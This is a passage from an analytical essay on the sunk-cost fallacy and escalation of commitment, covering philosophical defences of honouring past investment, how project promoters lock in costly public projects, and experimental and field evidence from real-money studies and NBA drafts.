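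Voters can also make politicians reluctant to cancel a project. In *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2002) notes that critics would treat a cancellation as an admission of failure, so a politician could lose office for making the choice that is best for the public. He thinks an elected official should still give public opinion some weight. But if voters dislike abandoning anything they have paid for, even a politician who doesn't share that bias will act as though she did.

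### Individuals or organizations

Branwen argues that convincing cases of sunk-cost behavior occur mostly in organizations, and that competition and other non-psychological pressures probably cause them. The main example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding despite its poor commercial prospects. In Branwen's account, coalitions of politicians and officials benefited from continuing at every point, even though their countries lost money. Branwen suspects that policing every doubtful project could be worse than tolerating some of them, because an organization that did so might become too cautious to start any.

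Branwen sees little sign that sunk-cost thinking harms individuals. Some researchers compared people's answers to sunk-cost questions with their scores on a 34-item index of bad outcomes, such as filing for bankruptcy, missing a flight or bouncing a check. After they allowed for differences in decision-making style, the correlation was only 0.13. Branwen suggests that people who persist may be giving up a little money to learn more, since someone who keeps switching projects never finds out how any of them would have turned out.

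Branwen's argument about organizations is persuasive, and the doubts about harm to individuals are a useful corrective. But Branwen's sources include a pooled analysis of 20 sunk-cost experiments that found a large effect, so the tendency is real in the laboratory, whether or not it does people serious harm. The learning explanation also fails in some well-known cases. In *Is sunk cost fallacy a fallacy*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader asked why anyone would go to a football game in a blizzard in order to learn, or why they would learn more by going if they had paid for the ticket. The same reader added that a problem confined to large organizations is still serious, given how much modern life depends on them.

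Branwen says that spreading responsibility encourages sunk-cost behavior in organizations, but the study he cites in a footnote found the reverse. People who had joined in a group decision to start a failing project escalated their commitment less often, and less severely, than people who were personally responsible.

### Acting for the sake of the past

Some philosophers think that past investment can matter in itself. Thomas Kelly made the best-known case in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). People can't change past events, but they can change what those events mean, as a Prindle Institute article (2022) that draws on his work explains. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples. If others have made great sacrifices for a worthwhile goal, a person may reasonably want to achieve it so that those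 sacrifices are not in vain.

In the lock-in formula, Kelly's argument adds to B, the benefit of finishing. Suppose a tunnel worth 150 to travelers would take another 160 to finish, and several workers have died digging it. If their families and the public value completing the workers' task at 20, the total benefit is 170 and finishing is worthwhile. This is a reason to persist only if finishing achieves what people made the sacrifices for. Completing an airliner that nobody buys would do very little to redeem the sacrifices made to build it. Weatherson also wanted a fuller account of which past actions deserve honoring. His example was the Boston Red Sox baseball team, which kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary.

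In a war, this argument for continuing can grow stronger as the prospects get worse, because every failed offensive adds to the sacrifices that victory would redeem. Kelly reports hearing from a physicist, Eugene Demler, that people in the Soviet Union commonly argued this way in the late 1980s for staying in Afghanistan.

Walton studies what he calls the argument from waste, which says that an effort should continue because stopping would waste the work already done. He thinks this is plainly a fallacy for an investor who holds a falling stock and only wants to make money. In an extreme example from his paper, a torturer refuses to stop before getting a confession because all the earlier torture would have been in vain. In other cases, Walton sees the argument as part of a sensible strategy of precommitment, which means acting now to influence one's own later choices. For example, Mary buys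 a $2,000 treadmill because she expects the expense to make her exercise.

Mary has a good reason to spend the money, but it is less clear that she has a reason to honor that spending later, and the habit she is relying on may be irrational in itself. Walton's practical advice is also closer to the ordinary rule of ignoring sunk costs than his defense suggests. He would have a discouraged doctoral student ask how close she is to finishing, how realistic her chances are, whether the remaining time will be wasted if she can't get an academic job, how dropping out would look and what she really wants, but not how many years she has already spent.

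Large public projects are rarely a form of precommitment. Ryan Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, distinguishes binding, such as buying an opera ticket to force yourself to go, from betting, such as buying one so that you can go if you feel like it. Doody finds it more plausible that Britain and France were betting on Concorde, and wanted the aircraft only if it would make money. When a bet like that fails, the funders have no earlier resolution to keep.

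Doody defends honoring sunk costs on different grounds. Someone who pays $100 for an opera ticket and then stays home is worse off than if she had never bought it. If she goes, she can tell a story in which nothing went wrong. Doody thinks people care about such stories because others prefer teammates whose plans work out. This explanation fits his example of a clerk who accidentally hands you an opera ticket in place of a $100 bill. You have lost the same money, but you feel no pressure to attend because no plan of yours has failed. The argument justifies going to the opera better than it justifies continuing a public project, where a flattering story may hide a bad decision from the people paying for it.

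A newer defense of persistence applies when the evidence is mixed. According to the business school IESE, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that people sometimes cannot rank their options because their preferences are incomplete, and that sticking to a choice then gives them consistency and stability. A city that cannot rank a new hospital against a new bridge does better to pick one than to keep switching. The argument does not justify continuing a project when stopping is clearly better.

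### Telling good reasons from bias

Each reason for persisting applies only under certain conditions, so a researcher can remove those conditions and see whether past spending still affects the decision.

| Reason for persisting | Past spending should stop mattering when |
|---|---|
| It is evidence of the remaining cost | The owner has a reliable estimate of the remaining cost |
| The next stage will resolve an uncertainty | Nothing important remains to learn |
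| The budget is running out | The owner can borrow |
| Partners value reliability | There are no partners, or the owner compensates them |
| The manager wants to look competent | Nobody will learn who made the decision |
| Nobody remembers the original reasons | Good records are at hand |
| Finishing would redeem a sacrifice | Finishing would no longer achieve the goal |

If people still persist after spending more when none of these reasons applies, bias is the most likely explanation. Arkes and Blumer's TV dinner study comes close to this case, since the students had no partners to impress and nothing to learn, yet some preferred the dinner that had cost more. Even then, people may be following a rule that usually serves them well. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton, whose work Branwen discusses, attribute the sunk-cost effect to overusing the rule "Don't waste".

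Some of the clearest tests of whether past investment drives persistence come from animals. In 1991, researchers gave some mother mice four pups to raise and others eight, then removed four pups from some of the larger litters a few hours before bringing in a male intruder. Mothers that still had eight pups defended them most fiercely. Those left with four fought no harder than mothers that had only ever had four, which suggests they were responding to the size of their current litter rather than the effort they had already put in. Nobody can run this test on governments, because no two governments have the same half-built railway after spending different amounts on it.

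McNamara and colleagues, in a 2002 study that Branwen quotes, examined a bank's attempts to keep its staff from lending more to failing borrowers. Closer monitoring and moving responsibility for a loan to someone else both reduced this escalation. But officers who faced the threat of either measure were more likely to keep rating a borrower as safer than it was, which allowed them to avoid the intervention. Lending to those borrowers then rose by more than 30% on average. Reluctance to waste past loans would not by itself explain why officers gave misleading ratings more often when an honest one would have meant losing control.

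## The case that promoters make projects hard to cancel

A project's promoters, the people who propose it and campaign for it, can mislead a funder before the funder spends anything, whereas the bank's loan officers hid trouble that had already appeared. If promoters win approval with a low estimate and spend enough before the true cost comes out, even a funder who ignores sunk costs will pay to finish, because by then finishing is the better choice. This can happen even if nobody on the funder's side is proud, afraid of losses or averse to waste.

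Bent Flyvbjerg, one of Cantarelli's co-authors, calls deliberately distorting estimates strategic misrepresentation and considers it lying. His survey *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) quotes a senior consultant who described one budget as "made because it could be accepted politically". Flyvbjerg expects the practice to be strongest in big, strategic projects, where political pressure is greatest.

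### Starting the money and keeping it flowing

Spinney (1990) described how this works in American weapons buying. Promoters use front loading to start a program on a small sum, then political engineering to spread its money, jobs and profits over as many important congressional districts as possible. When the true cost becomes clear, voters who depend on the program press their representatives to keep paying.

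Front loading took advantage of the fact that the Pentagon planned five years ahead while Congress voted money one year at a time. The planners assumed that budgets would grow faster than before, that spending on new weapons would outpace spending on salaries and maintenance, and that each weapon would become cheaper to make as production sped up. These assumptions made room for many programs, because each needed only a modest sum at first and the large bills came in later years. In 1981 and 1982 the Pentagon added 31 programs to its purchases.

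The defense plan for 1983 to 1987 assumed a budget of $401 billion in its last year, but Congress approved $286 billion. The shortfall over the five years was $305 billion. Yet in that time the Pentagon cancelled only one major investment program, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and it did so because the gun performed badly. It kept the other programs going by buying less of each, more slowly. The Air Force had planned to buy 390 F-15 fighters in those years and expected the cost of each to fall by 26%. Congress paid for 207, and the cost of each rose by 4%.

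Spinney thinks complex weapons suit both practices. Early on, nobody knows what a complex aircraft will cost or how well it will perform, so an official can give a low estimate that nobody can prove is a lie. A complex aircraft also has more subsystems, so the work can be spread among more subcontractors in more districts. Officials who want a program to survive therefore have a reason to prefer a complex weapon to a simple one. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because complexity also raises costs when officials act in good faith, and generals may sincerely believe that complex weapons win wars.

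In December 1982 John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, told a seminar in Washington that it was too late to stop the expansion of the fleet to 600 ships, "because we front-loaded the budget". Most of the money was still to come, and Spinney concedes that Lehman soon turned out to be wrong. Congress had other constituents to satisfy, and by 1990 the military chiefs were planning for 488 ships. Front loading seems to have protected individual programs from cancellation much better than it protected the total budget.

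### A hole in the ground

Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, described a similar tactic in his *San Francisco Chronicle* column of July 28, 2013, quoted in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014). The city's new Transbay bus and rail terminal was about $300 million over budget. Brown wrote that this should shock nobody, because in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment", and people would never approve anything if they knew the real cost. The idea, he wrote, was to start digging a hole and make it so big that the city had to find the money to fill it.

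The city did find the money. According to SocketSite's *Transbay Center Project Running $300 Million Over Budget*, the terminal's authority planned to cover the gap with funds meant for the next phase, the tracks that would bring in trains. *As Price Tag Skyrockets, S.F.'s Transbay Terminal Needs a Bailout* (Brasuell 2016) put the cost of the first phase at $2.259 billion, up from an estimate of $1.189 billion in 2008, and reported that the city was preparing to borrow $260 million more. The terminal opened in 2018 without trains. Brown had left office four years before the 2008 estimate, so his column is better evidence of what insiders took for granted than of who set that figure or why.

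Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* reports that Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's park, bridge and highway building for decades, often said that once you had driven a stake into the ground, nobody would make you pull it up. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives an early example. In 1923 Moses wanted $15 million for parks but could not get it before 1925. Governor Al Smith set aside $225,000 to begin with, and Moses started spending at once.

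That was 1.5% of the money. Under the lock-in formula, spending so little locks in a project only if the project is almost worth its full cost or the termination cost is high. Moses was probably counting on the embarrassment of abandoning a park that the public had already seen begun, which is part of the termination cost. He later used contracts to make public authorities hard to close. The authorities that built New York's bridges were supposed to close once they had paid off their bonds. Caro describes how Moses gained the power to issue forty-year bonds and replace them every thirty-nine years, so that an authority could stay in debt and never have to close.

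The order of construction can also make a project hard to cancel. City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market research institute, applied Brown's remark to California's high-speed railway. In 2008 voters approved $9.95 billion in bonds for a line estimated at under $40 billion. The estimate later reached $118 billion, and the governor cut it to $64 billion by accepting slower trains. By 2016 the planners had postponed the mountain crossing into Southern California and decided to build the easier section toward San Jose first. An owner who wanted to learn the line's cost would start with the mountains. Starting on flat ground adds to spending while the largest uncertainty remains, though planners who are short of money may have no other way to open a usable line.

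The economist Albert Hirschman made a more respectable version of Brown's claim that nothing would get built on honest figures. He argued in 1967 that people underestimate both the difficulty of large projects and their own ability to overcome it, so ignorance helpfully gets good projects started. He called this the Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg objects that Hirschman studied only 11 projects, and that forecasters tend to be too hopeful about benefits as well as costs. Rail projects overrun their budgets by 44.7% on average, and their passenger numbers fall 51.4% short of the forecast. If both averages apply to a railway with an approved cost of 100 and a forecast benefit of 150, and benefits follow passenger numbers, the railway really costs about 145 and brings about 73. Its lock-in point, where the remaining cost equals the benefit, is about 72, so it is locked in before the approved money runs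 out.

Flyvbjerg adds that some worthwhile projects, including the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao and the Paris to Lyon high-speed line, came in on budget, so projects can get built without deception.

### What a promoter can change

A project passes its lock-in point when spending exceeds S* = C − B + V − T, where C is the true cost, B is the benefit, V is the salvage value and T is the termination cost. Promoters can't easily change the true cost, and exaggerating the benefit doesn't increase it, but they have much more control over the salvage value and the termination cost.

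In the tunnel example, the approved cost is 100, the true cost is 250 and the benefit is 150. If the tunnel's machines and land would sell for 40 and stopping costs nothing, the lock-in point is 140. The owner should therefore still stop when the builders have spent the approved 100 and ask for more. The steps in the table are cumulative.

| What the promoter does | Effect on the formula | Lock-in point |
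|---|---|---|
| Nothing | V = 40, T = 0 | 140 |
| Buys machines and land that suit only this tunnel | V falls to 0 | 100 |
| Signs contracts with penalties of 30 | T rises to 30 | 70 |
| Spreads the jobs so that legislators count closure as a loss of 20 | T rises to 50 | 50 |

The promoter now has to hide the true cost only until half of the approved budget is spent. But if the penalties are pure transfers and the workers would soon find other jobs, the country's lock-in point is still the full budget. When spending is between those two points, the legislators will finish a tunnel that the country would do better to abandon.

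A project that spends faster reaches the same lock-in point sooner. Suppose auditors discover the true cost after four months. If the crew spends 10 a month, it has used 40 by then, and the legislators still have reason to stop. If it spends 25 a month, it has already used 100, and the legislators no longer have reason to stop.

A very large overrun is harder for a promoter to exploit. If the tunnel will really cost 400 and the owner learns this after spending 100, it should stop under any of the conditions in the table, because finishing would cost another 300 for a benefit of 150. The promoter can get around this by revealing the overrun in installments. Once the owner has spent 100, he announces a total of 220, which leaves 120 to pay for a benefit of 150. At 220 he raises the total to 340, which again leaves 120. At 340 he admits that the total is 400, and the last 60 is easily worth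 paying. The owner loses 250 in total, but would have lost only 100 by stopping when the promoter first announced an overrun.

Each of these steps can also have an innocent reason. A contractor who buys equipment for one job will want protection against cancellation, and tunneling machines often suit only one tunnel. Fast construction is usually good management. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that each extra year of building was associated with a cost overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher. An outsider can't infer a promoter's intentions from the contracts alone.

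### A funder who cannot refuse

The economist János Kornai noticed that firms in socialist economies ran up losses because they expected the state to cover them, and called this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations of why the state paid were political, such as the government's fear of unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender who cares only about profit can have the same problem.

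In their model a manager asks a bank to fund a project. She knows whether it is quick or slow, but the bank can't tell until it has paid for the first stage. Suppose that each stage costs 100. A quick project is complete after one stage and returns 120. A slow project returns nothing after the first stage and 130 after the second. The bank's profit on a slow project depends on when it does the sum:

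From the start: 130 − 200 = −70

From the midpoint: 130 − 100 = 30

A bank that knew the project was slow would refuse to fund it. But a bank that finds out after lending the first 100 loses 100 if it stops and only 70 if it pays again, so it pays. Suppose the manager gains 10 in reputation and experience from a finished project and loses 5 if the bank stops it halfway. She applies because she can foresee the second payment. None of this requires anyone to be biased, and the only deception the manager needs is to pass her project off as a quick one.

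Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants have slow projects. The bank earns 20 on each of the 80 quick projects and loses 70 on each slow one, which leaves it 200 overall. If it could bind itself never to make a second payment, the managers of slow projects would expect to lose 5 each and wouldn't apply, and the bank would earn 1,600. But announcing this policy wouldn't convince them, because the bank would be 30 worse off each time it refused a second payment.

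Dewatripont and Maskin's answer is to divide the money among lenders, so that the first bank has only 100 and a second bank must provide the rest. This makes refinancing less attractive because of how the lenders monitor projects. Suppose a slow project returns 325 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the first bank can raise the chance of success by supervising the manager, at a cost that rises with the square of that chance. A bank with enough money for both stages would aim for an 80% chance of success, at a cost of 130. Its expected return is 260, which leaves the net 130 in the example.

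The second bank can't see how well the first one supervises. If it expects an 80% chance of success, it asks for 125 of the 325 that a success returns, to recover its 100 on average. That leaves the first bank only 200 from a success, so it has less reason to supervise and aims for about a 49% chance. But the second bank foresees this and asks for about 203, which cuts the first bank's share to 122 and its target to 30%. At 30% the second bank would need 333, more than the project can return. The refinancing falls through, and managers of slow projects don't apply because they know it will.

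Having many funders does not guarantee this discipline. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France had many private investors, and Flyvbjerg reports that its builders finished it although construction cost 80% more than planned. The investors lost heavily when the tunnel's owner, Eurotunnel, became insolvent. Unlike the projects in the model, the tunnel also had the support of two governments.

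A lender who can't pay for a second stage will turn away excellent slow projects along with bad ones. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy of small lenders can settle into funding only quick projects with modest returns, even though everyone would be better off with large, more patient lenders.

A government that cares about more than profit is easier to exploit than a bank. Suppose a slow project needs a second investment of 100, which will return only 95. A bank would stop, but a government that also counts the manager's benefit of 10 would value the return at 105 and continue. Governments can also borrow or print money, so they can rarely claim to have run out of it. McAfee and colleagues thought that a reputation for finishing what one starts would attract useful partners, but it will also attract managers whose projects should never have begun. The Treasury's rule of ignoring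 sunk costs has the same weakness. It gives the right answer for each half-built project, but a promoter who knows that officials follow it can plan to get a project to that stage.

### Whether contracts buy votes

Political engineering works only if legislators respond to jobs in their districts. In Spinney's main example, some members of Congress tried to cancel the B-2 stealth bomber in July 1989. Northrop, its main contractor, then released figures showing that the program supported tens of thousands of jobs in 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts. Ron Dellums, who chaired a House subcommittee on military research, complained that the program was getting "shopped like a piece of meat".

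The next summer the House refused to pay for more B-2s, even though 88% of its districts had jobs from the program, and the Senate halved the administration's request. Spreading the work so widely may even have weakened its effect on House votes, because 40,000 jobs, if divided evenly among 383 districts, would be only about 100 in each. The contracts may have limited the damage, since production continued on the 15 bombers that Congress had already paid for.

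By contrast, Spinney says Defense Secretary Dick Cheney found it very hard to stop production of the F-14 fighter and the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, because both had subcontracts all over the country. Cheney cancelled none of the six new aircraft programs he reviewed in 1990. He cut the planned number of B-2s from 132 to 75, which saved only 19% of the total cost and raised the cost of each bomber by 43%. This fits the idea that programs are easier to shrink than to cancel, but Cheney may also have thought the military needed all six.

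Case studies like these tend to feature programs whose supporters fought hard. Studies comparing many legislators have mostly found no systematic effect of local defense money on support for military spending, according to the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe. In *Perpetuating the US Military Economy*, which opens her book *The American Warfare State*, she argues that these studies wrongly treated a defense dollar as equally important everywhere and often lacked data on private contractors or subcontracts. She mapped both and found that members have a strong interest in continued defense spending when their districts depend heavily on the defense industry because there is little other industry there.

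Thorpe's result makes political engineering more credible, but it supports a narrower claim than Spinney's. A plant in a small town with few other employers may win a vote that a few subcontracts in a large city would not. It is also hard to tell whether defense money changes votes, since contractors may build where politicians already favor the military, and voters who work in defense may elect such politicians. Politicians who support defense budgets in general also may not vote to save one failing program.

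Spinney has kept to the stronger version of the claim. In *Sleepwalking Into a Nuclear Arms Race with Russia*, published in 2017 by the watchdog group POGO, he and the aircraft designer Pierre Sprey predicted that the modernization of American nuclear weapons would become unstoppable once its money was reaching hundreds of congressional districts. They expected its cost to grow from an early estimate of $1 trillion over 30 years to at least $3 trillion. Their example was the F-35 fighter, which kept its funding through long delays and technical failures. But the F-35 is a single program that survived, and Congress may have had military reasons to want it.

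### The same trap without a lie

A low estimate can lock in a project even if no one meant to deceive, because the formula includes the true cost and the spending so far but not the promoter's intentions.

Honest errors can even produce overruns on average when a funder chooses among projects. Suppose a government considers five railways that would each bring benefits of 110 but actually cost 120, so it should build none of them. Its engineers estimate the costs at 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160, so the average estimate is exactly right. The government approves the two railways that seem to cost less than 110. Their estimates average 90, so together they overrun by a third, and each passes its lock-in point after the government has spent only 10 on it.

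Flyvbjerg makes a similar point about dishonest estimates. The projects that look best on paper are often the ones with the largest underestimates, an effect he calls the survival of the unfittest. A government might reject a tunnel with an honest estimate of 120 and choose one with a low-balled estimate of 100 that will really cost 250.

He also argues that strategic misrepresentation would produce the consistent bias in outcomes. Optimism and the selection of low estimates would produce it too. Larger overruns where projects compete hardest for money would not settle the question either. Promoters have more reason to lie there, but a funder choosing among more projects will also pick more extreme underestimates, even if everyone is honest. Better evidence would be an internal estimate from the time of approval that was much higher than the published one. Public remarks like Lehman's and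 Brown's show that some insiders understand the tactic, but not how often they use it.

Whether managers know that their projects are slow matters to a funder deciding whether to refuse a second payment. In the example with 100 applicants, a firm refusal keeps away the 20 managers with slow projects if they know their projects are slow. If they sincerely believe that their projects are quick, they will apply anyway, and each refusal will turn a loss of 70 into a loss of 100. The bank would then lose 400, instead of earning 200 by refinancing everyone. Refusal can still help if the threat makes honest managers check their estimates or work faster. Dewatripont and Maskin expect much the same result when the manager's effort, rather than the type of project, decides how long the work takes.

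## Whether past spending changes decisions when the money is real

The explanations of why failing projects continue make different predictions about how past spending affects decisions. Suppose a researcher varies only the amount already spent, keeping the remaining cost, the benefit and the available information the same. A level-headed owner would make the same decision each time. So would a funder trapped by a promoter, because by then finishing pays better than stopping. Someone who can't bear to cut losses would be keener to continue the more they had spent.

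Students' answers to stories about planes and ski trips fit the last prediction, but those answers had no financial consequences. Researchers have therefore looked for the sunk-cost effect among people with something at stake, including households, drivers and the managers of basketball teams. Guenzel (2025, *In Too Deep*) looked for it in companies that had bought other companies. With real stakes the effect is often smaller, and in one laboratory experiment it reversed.

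### What the average experiment found

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled escalation studies to compare the theories. According to the Project Management Institute's *The psychology of project termination*, sunk costs, self-justification and closeness to completion had attracted far more research than the other causes. Experiments often mix these three causes, as Arkes and Blumer's plane story did.

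In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) pooled about 100 samples of participants from studies that deliberately varied how much money someone had already spent. The effect averaged 0.50 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually vary. At that size, there is a roughly 64% chance that a random person from the group with high past spending would be more inclined to stick with the investment than a random person from the group with little or none. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

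They also separated decisions about whether to use something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, from decisions about whether to keep funding a project that needs more money before it yields anything.

| Decision and participants | Samples | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Using something already bought | 38 | 0.58 |
| Continuing a project | 62 | 0.44 |
| Continuing a project, students only | 46 | 0.55 |
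| Continuing a project, other participants | 12 | −0.21 |

The difference between 0.58 and 0.44 could easily be chance. The last row matters more for governments and companies. Participants who weren't students were slightly more likely to stop when more money had been spent, though the average is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Once Roth and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies, the gap between students and everyone else was no longer statistically significant. Only three of their samples were of people who weren't students and were familiar with economic decisions.

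Nearly all the project evidence is also hypothetical, with 58 of the 62 samples coming from stories. The other four averaged 0.38, which was again indistinguishable from zero. The 0.44 figure therefore describes fairly well how students respond to stories about projects, but it is weak evidence of what managers do.

Time seems to have opposite effects on the two kinds of decision. When people used something soon after paying for it, the average effect was 0.89, but it fell to about 0.28 after a delay. This fits the theater experiment, in which the customers who had paid full price went more often only in the first half of the season. For projects, the effect was about zero when the two decisions were close together and 0.71 when they were far apart. Roth and colleagues suggest that elapsed time can itself feel like an investment. If so, long projects such as railways and weapons programs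 would be harder to stop. But the delays were mostly imaginary too, so students read that years had passed without having spent those years defending a project.

The pooled results are ambiguous about whether business training reduces the sunk-cost effect. In decisions about projects, the average effect was 0.17 for participants with a business background and 0.64 for those without one, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. In decisions about things already bought, the two groups were almost the same. In a survey of bank employees about a vacation they had already paid for, even those with training in economic decisions showed the effect. People may recognize a sunk cost more easily in a business plan than in a personal decision.

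Answers to hypothetical stories also depend on details unrelated to past spending. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) rewrote the plane story in two versions, both with $5 million of the company's $10 million budget already spent. In one, the project would close unless the manager authorized more money. In the other, it would continue unless the manager ordered a stop. Students in Hong Kong rated their willingness to continue at 57 out of 100 in the first version and 40 in the second. Across four experiments, the average difference was 0.37 standard deviations, nearly as large as the pooled effect of past spending on project decisions.

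Feldman and Wong propose that bad news makes people want to act, and that continuing counts as acting when it requires signing an authorization. The result is a reason not to read too much into any one story, since an experimenter can change people's willingness to continue without changing the sunk cost.

### When participants can lose money

Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave people the same kind of choice twice, once as a hypothetical scenario and once for real money. In the real-money version, the researchers varied the size of the initial investment in a project, and participants then decided whether to end the project or pay more to finish it. The larger the initial investment, the less likely participants were to continue.

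The hypothetical version produced the usual sunk-cost effect. Negrini and colleagues found that the effect reversed with real money even among people who had shown it strongly in the hypothetical version, so the two results do not come from different kinds of people. Making participants responsible for the first investment made no difference. People with a stronger dislike of waste did not respond more strongly to sunk costs.

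Their first explanation combines risk aversion with narrow bracketing, which means judging a choice in isolation from the rest of one's wealth. Suppose a participant starts with 100 and has to spend some of it on the first investment. Finishing the project costs another 30 and has a 50% chance of earning 80, otherwise nothing, so finishing gains 10 on average. Suppose also that the participant values the money left at the end by its square root, a simple way to represent risk aversion.

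After a first investment of 10, with 90 left:

Stop: √90 ≈ 9.5

Continue: ½ × √60 + ½ × √140 ≈ 9.8

After a first investment of 70, with 30 left:

Stop: √30 ≈ 5.5

Continue: ½ × √0 + ½ × √80 ≈ 4.5

The participant finishes the project after the smaller investment but stops after the larger one, although the future cost and prospects are the same. The larger investment has left them with so little money that losing another 30 would be painful. Someone who also counted 10,000 in savings at home would hardly notice the difference and would finish in both cases.

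Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, can have the same effect. Suppose the participant regards anything below 25 as a loss, and losses hurt twice as much as gains please. With 90 left, neither outcome of the project could bring the total below 25, so the participant continues because the project gains money on average. With 30 left, stopping leaves the participant 5 above 25. Continuing could leave the participant 25 below, which feels like a loss of 50, or 55 above. Those average to a gain of 2.5, which is less than 5, so stopping is better.

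Negrini and colleagues found that being in the territory of losses made people invest less. Prospect theory is usually used to explain the opposite behavior, as with the manager who gambled after losing 100. Dislike of losses can therefore push people in either direction, depending on what they count as a loss and whether they still have something to protect.

The reversal has some precedent. *The Influence of Anger and Sunk Cost Bias on Project Status* lists studies from 1977, 1986 and 1990 in which higher sunk costs went with more stopping. Roth and colleagues describe another experiment, a computer game in which participants paid for each trip between islands and each dig for treasure. Most ignored the cost of the voyage when they decided whether to keep digging.

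Still, the experiment is a poor model of how officials and chief executives decide whether to continue a project, because they mostly spend other people's money. The participants' earlier investment reduced what they could take home. If a first investment of 70 had left the participant just as rich as one of 10, the reasoning in the example would no longer apply, and the reversal might disappear too.

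Experiments on effort offer a partial test, because working hard on a task does not reduce the money a person has left to risk. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers fixed their plans in advance. People who had put in effort themselves were more likely to persist, even when stopping would waste nothing. They also persisted more when a partner had made the effort. The second result agrees with Olivola's research on other people's sunk costs, and these experiments measured what participants did rather than what they said they would do.

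### Paying more and using more

In shops and theaters, researchers can watch what people do after paying different prices, but the price also affects who buys. As Guenzel explains, a person who buys at a high price probably wants the product more than the average person who buys at a low one, and so will tend to use it more, whatever it cost.

Arkes and Blumer avoided this problem because their ticket seller gave discounts at random to people who had already come to buy. But Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, pointed out that theatergoers who got discounts might have concluded that the plays were not very good. Camerer and Weber called this criticism picky.

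A larger test took place in Zambia. The economists Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold households a solution for purifying drinking water, varied the price and measured how much they used. Their 2010 paper reported no consistent evidence that people who had paid more used more. Roth and colleagues think it would be wrong to conclude from this that the sunk-cost effect does not exist. Households can store the solution, so leaving some in the bottle does not waste it the way an empty theater seat wastes a ticket. Buyers may also think less about the price than people reading a story that states it. Both points are reasonable, but if the effect disappears when a product can be stored or buyers think less about the price, it is not a general rule of behavior.

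In contrast to the water result, Guenzel cites a 2017 study by Ho, Png and Reza as evidence that sunk costs affect how much Singaporeans drive. Both results concern how much people use something they own, and together they show that paying more does not always lead to more use. The effect of payment may also change over time. In a study of health-club members by Gourville and Soman, attendance was highest right after members paid.

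Auctions come closer to escalation, because a bidder must keep spending to stay in. The best-known example is the dollar auction, in which two players bid for a dollar bill and both must pay their last bid. A player who has bid 90 cents against a rival's 95 loses 90 cents by quitting but breaks even by winning at a dollar. Each further bid can therefore be sensible, as finishing the tunnel was, even though the players may together pay far more than a dollar. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* examines commercial auctions in which every bid adds to the bidder's costs. These costs do not improve the bidder's chance of winning, so past spending is easier to separate from progress. Guenzel counts the study as evidence that sunk costs affect how consumers bid.

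### Basketball players who cost a high draft pick

Unlike government projects, professional sport gives researchers hundreds of similar decisions, with a public record of how well each one turned out. Each year the teams of the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in a draft, and weaker teams generally choose earlier. An early pick is valuable, and a player chosen early usually earns more. Once a team has used a pick, it can't get it back, so the coach should give the most time on court to whoever plays best.

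Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, compared players from the 1980 to 1986 drafts who had similar records for scoring, toughness and quickness, allowing for injuries and trades. Players picked earlier still got more time on court, stayed in the league longer and were less likely to change teams. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, report the size of the effect on playing time. Each place higher in the draft added about 23 minutes over a player's second season and about 14 over his fifth. The second-season gap between the first pick and the twenty-ninth comes to 638 minutes, or nearly eight minutes a game.

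A team may have good reasons to favor a player it drafted early. Camerer and Weber listed several and expected the effect to disappear once they controlled for them. Weak teams choose first, so their early picks may play a lot because the team has no one better. Fans may buy tickets to see a famous newcomer. Most importantly, draft position may reflect talent that last season's statistics miss.

They collected data on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts and first reproduced the original result. The effect of draft position remained when they added measures of the available substitutes and an expert's pre-draft ranking of the players. Finally, they predicted each player's current performance from everything known about him, including his draft position, and tested whether draft position still affected playing time after allowing for that prediction. It did, but only in the second and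 third seasons, and the effect was about half as large as before. Each place higher in the draft added about 14 minutes of playing time over the second season and 2 over the fifth. The estimated gap between the first and twenty-ninth picks was therefore about five minutes a game in the second season and less than one in the fifth.

The method assumes that teams correctly judge how much a draft position reveals about talent. The economist Erik Eyster raised the possibility that teams instead start out too optimistic and learn slowly. Suppose a team expects an early pick to score 16 points a game and a late pick to score 8, but both average 10. If the team gives its first impression as much weight as one season of results, it will rate the players at 13 and 9 after one season, 12 and 9.3 after two, and 11.2 and 9.6 after four. The early pick will play more and the advantage will fade with time,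 as in the data, even though the team is not trying to justify a wasted pick.

Camerer and Weber conceded that their results could fit such slow learning. They added that the team most enthusiastic about a player is also the most likely to draft him, so teams tend to overrate the players they get. They had hoped trades would help separate the explanations, since a new team has no wasted draft pick to justify. But they found no clear sign that the effect of draft position disappeared when a player moved, a result that is easier to explain if draft position carries information about talent.

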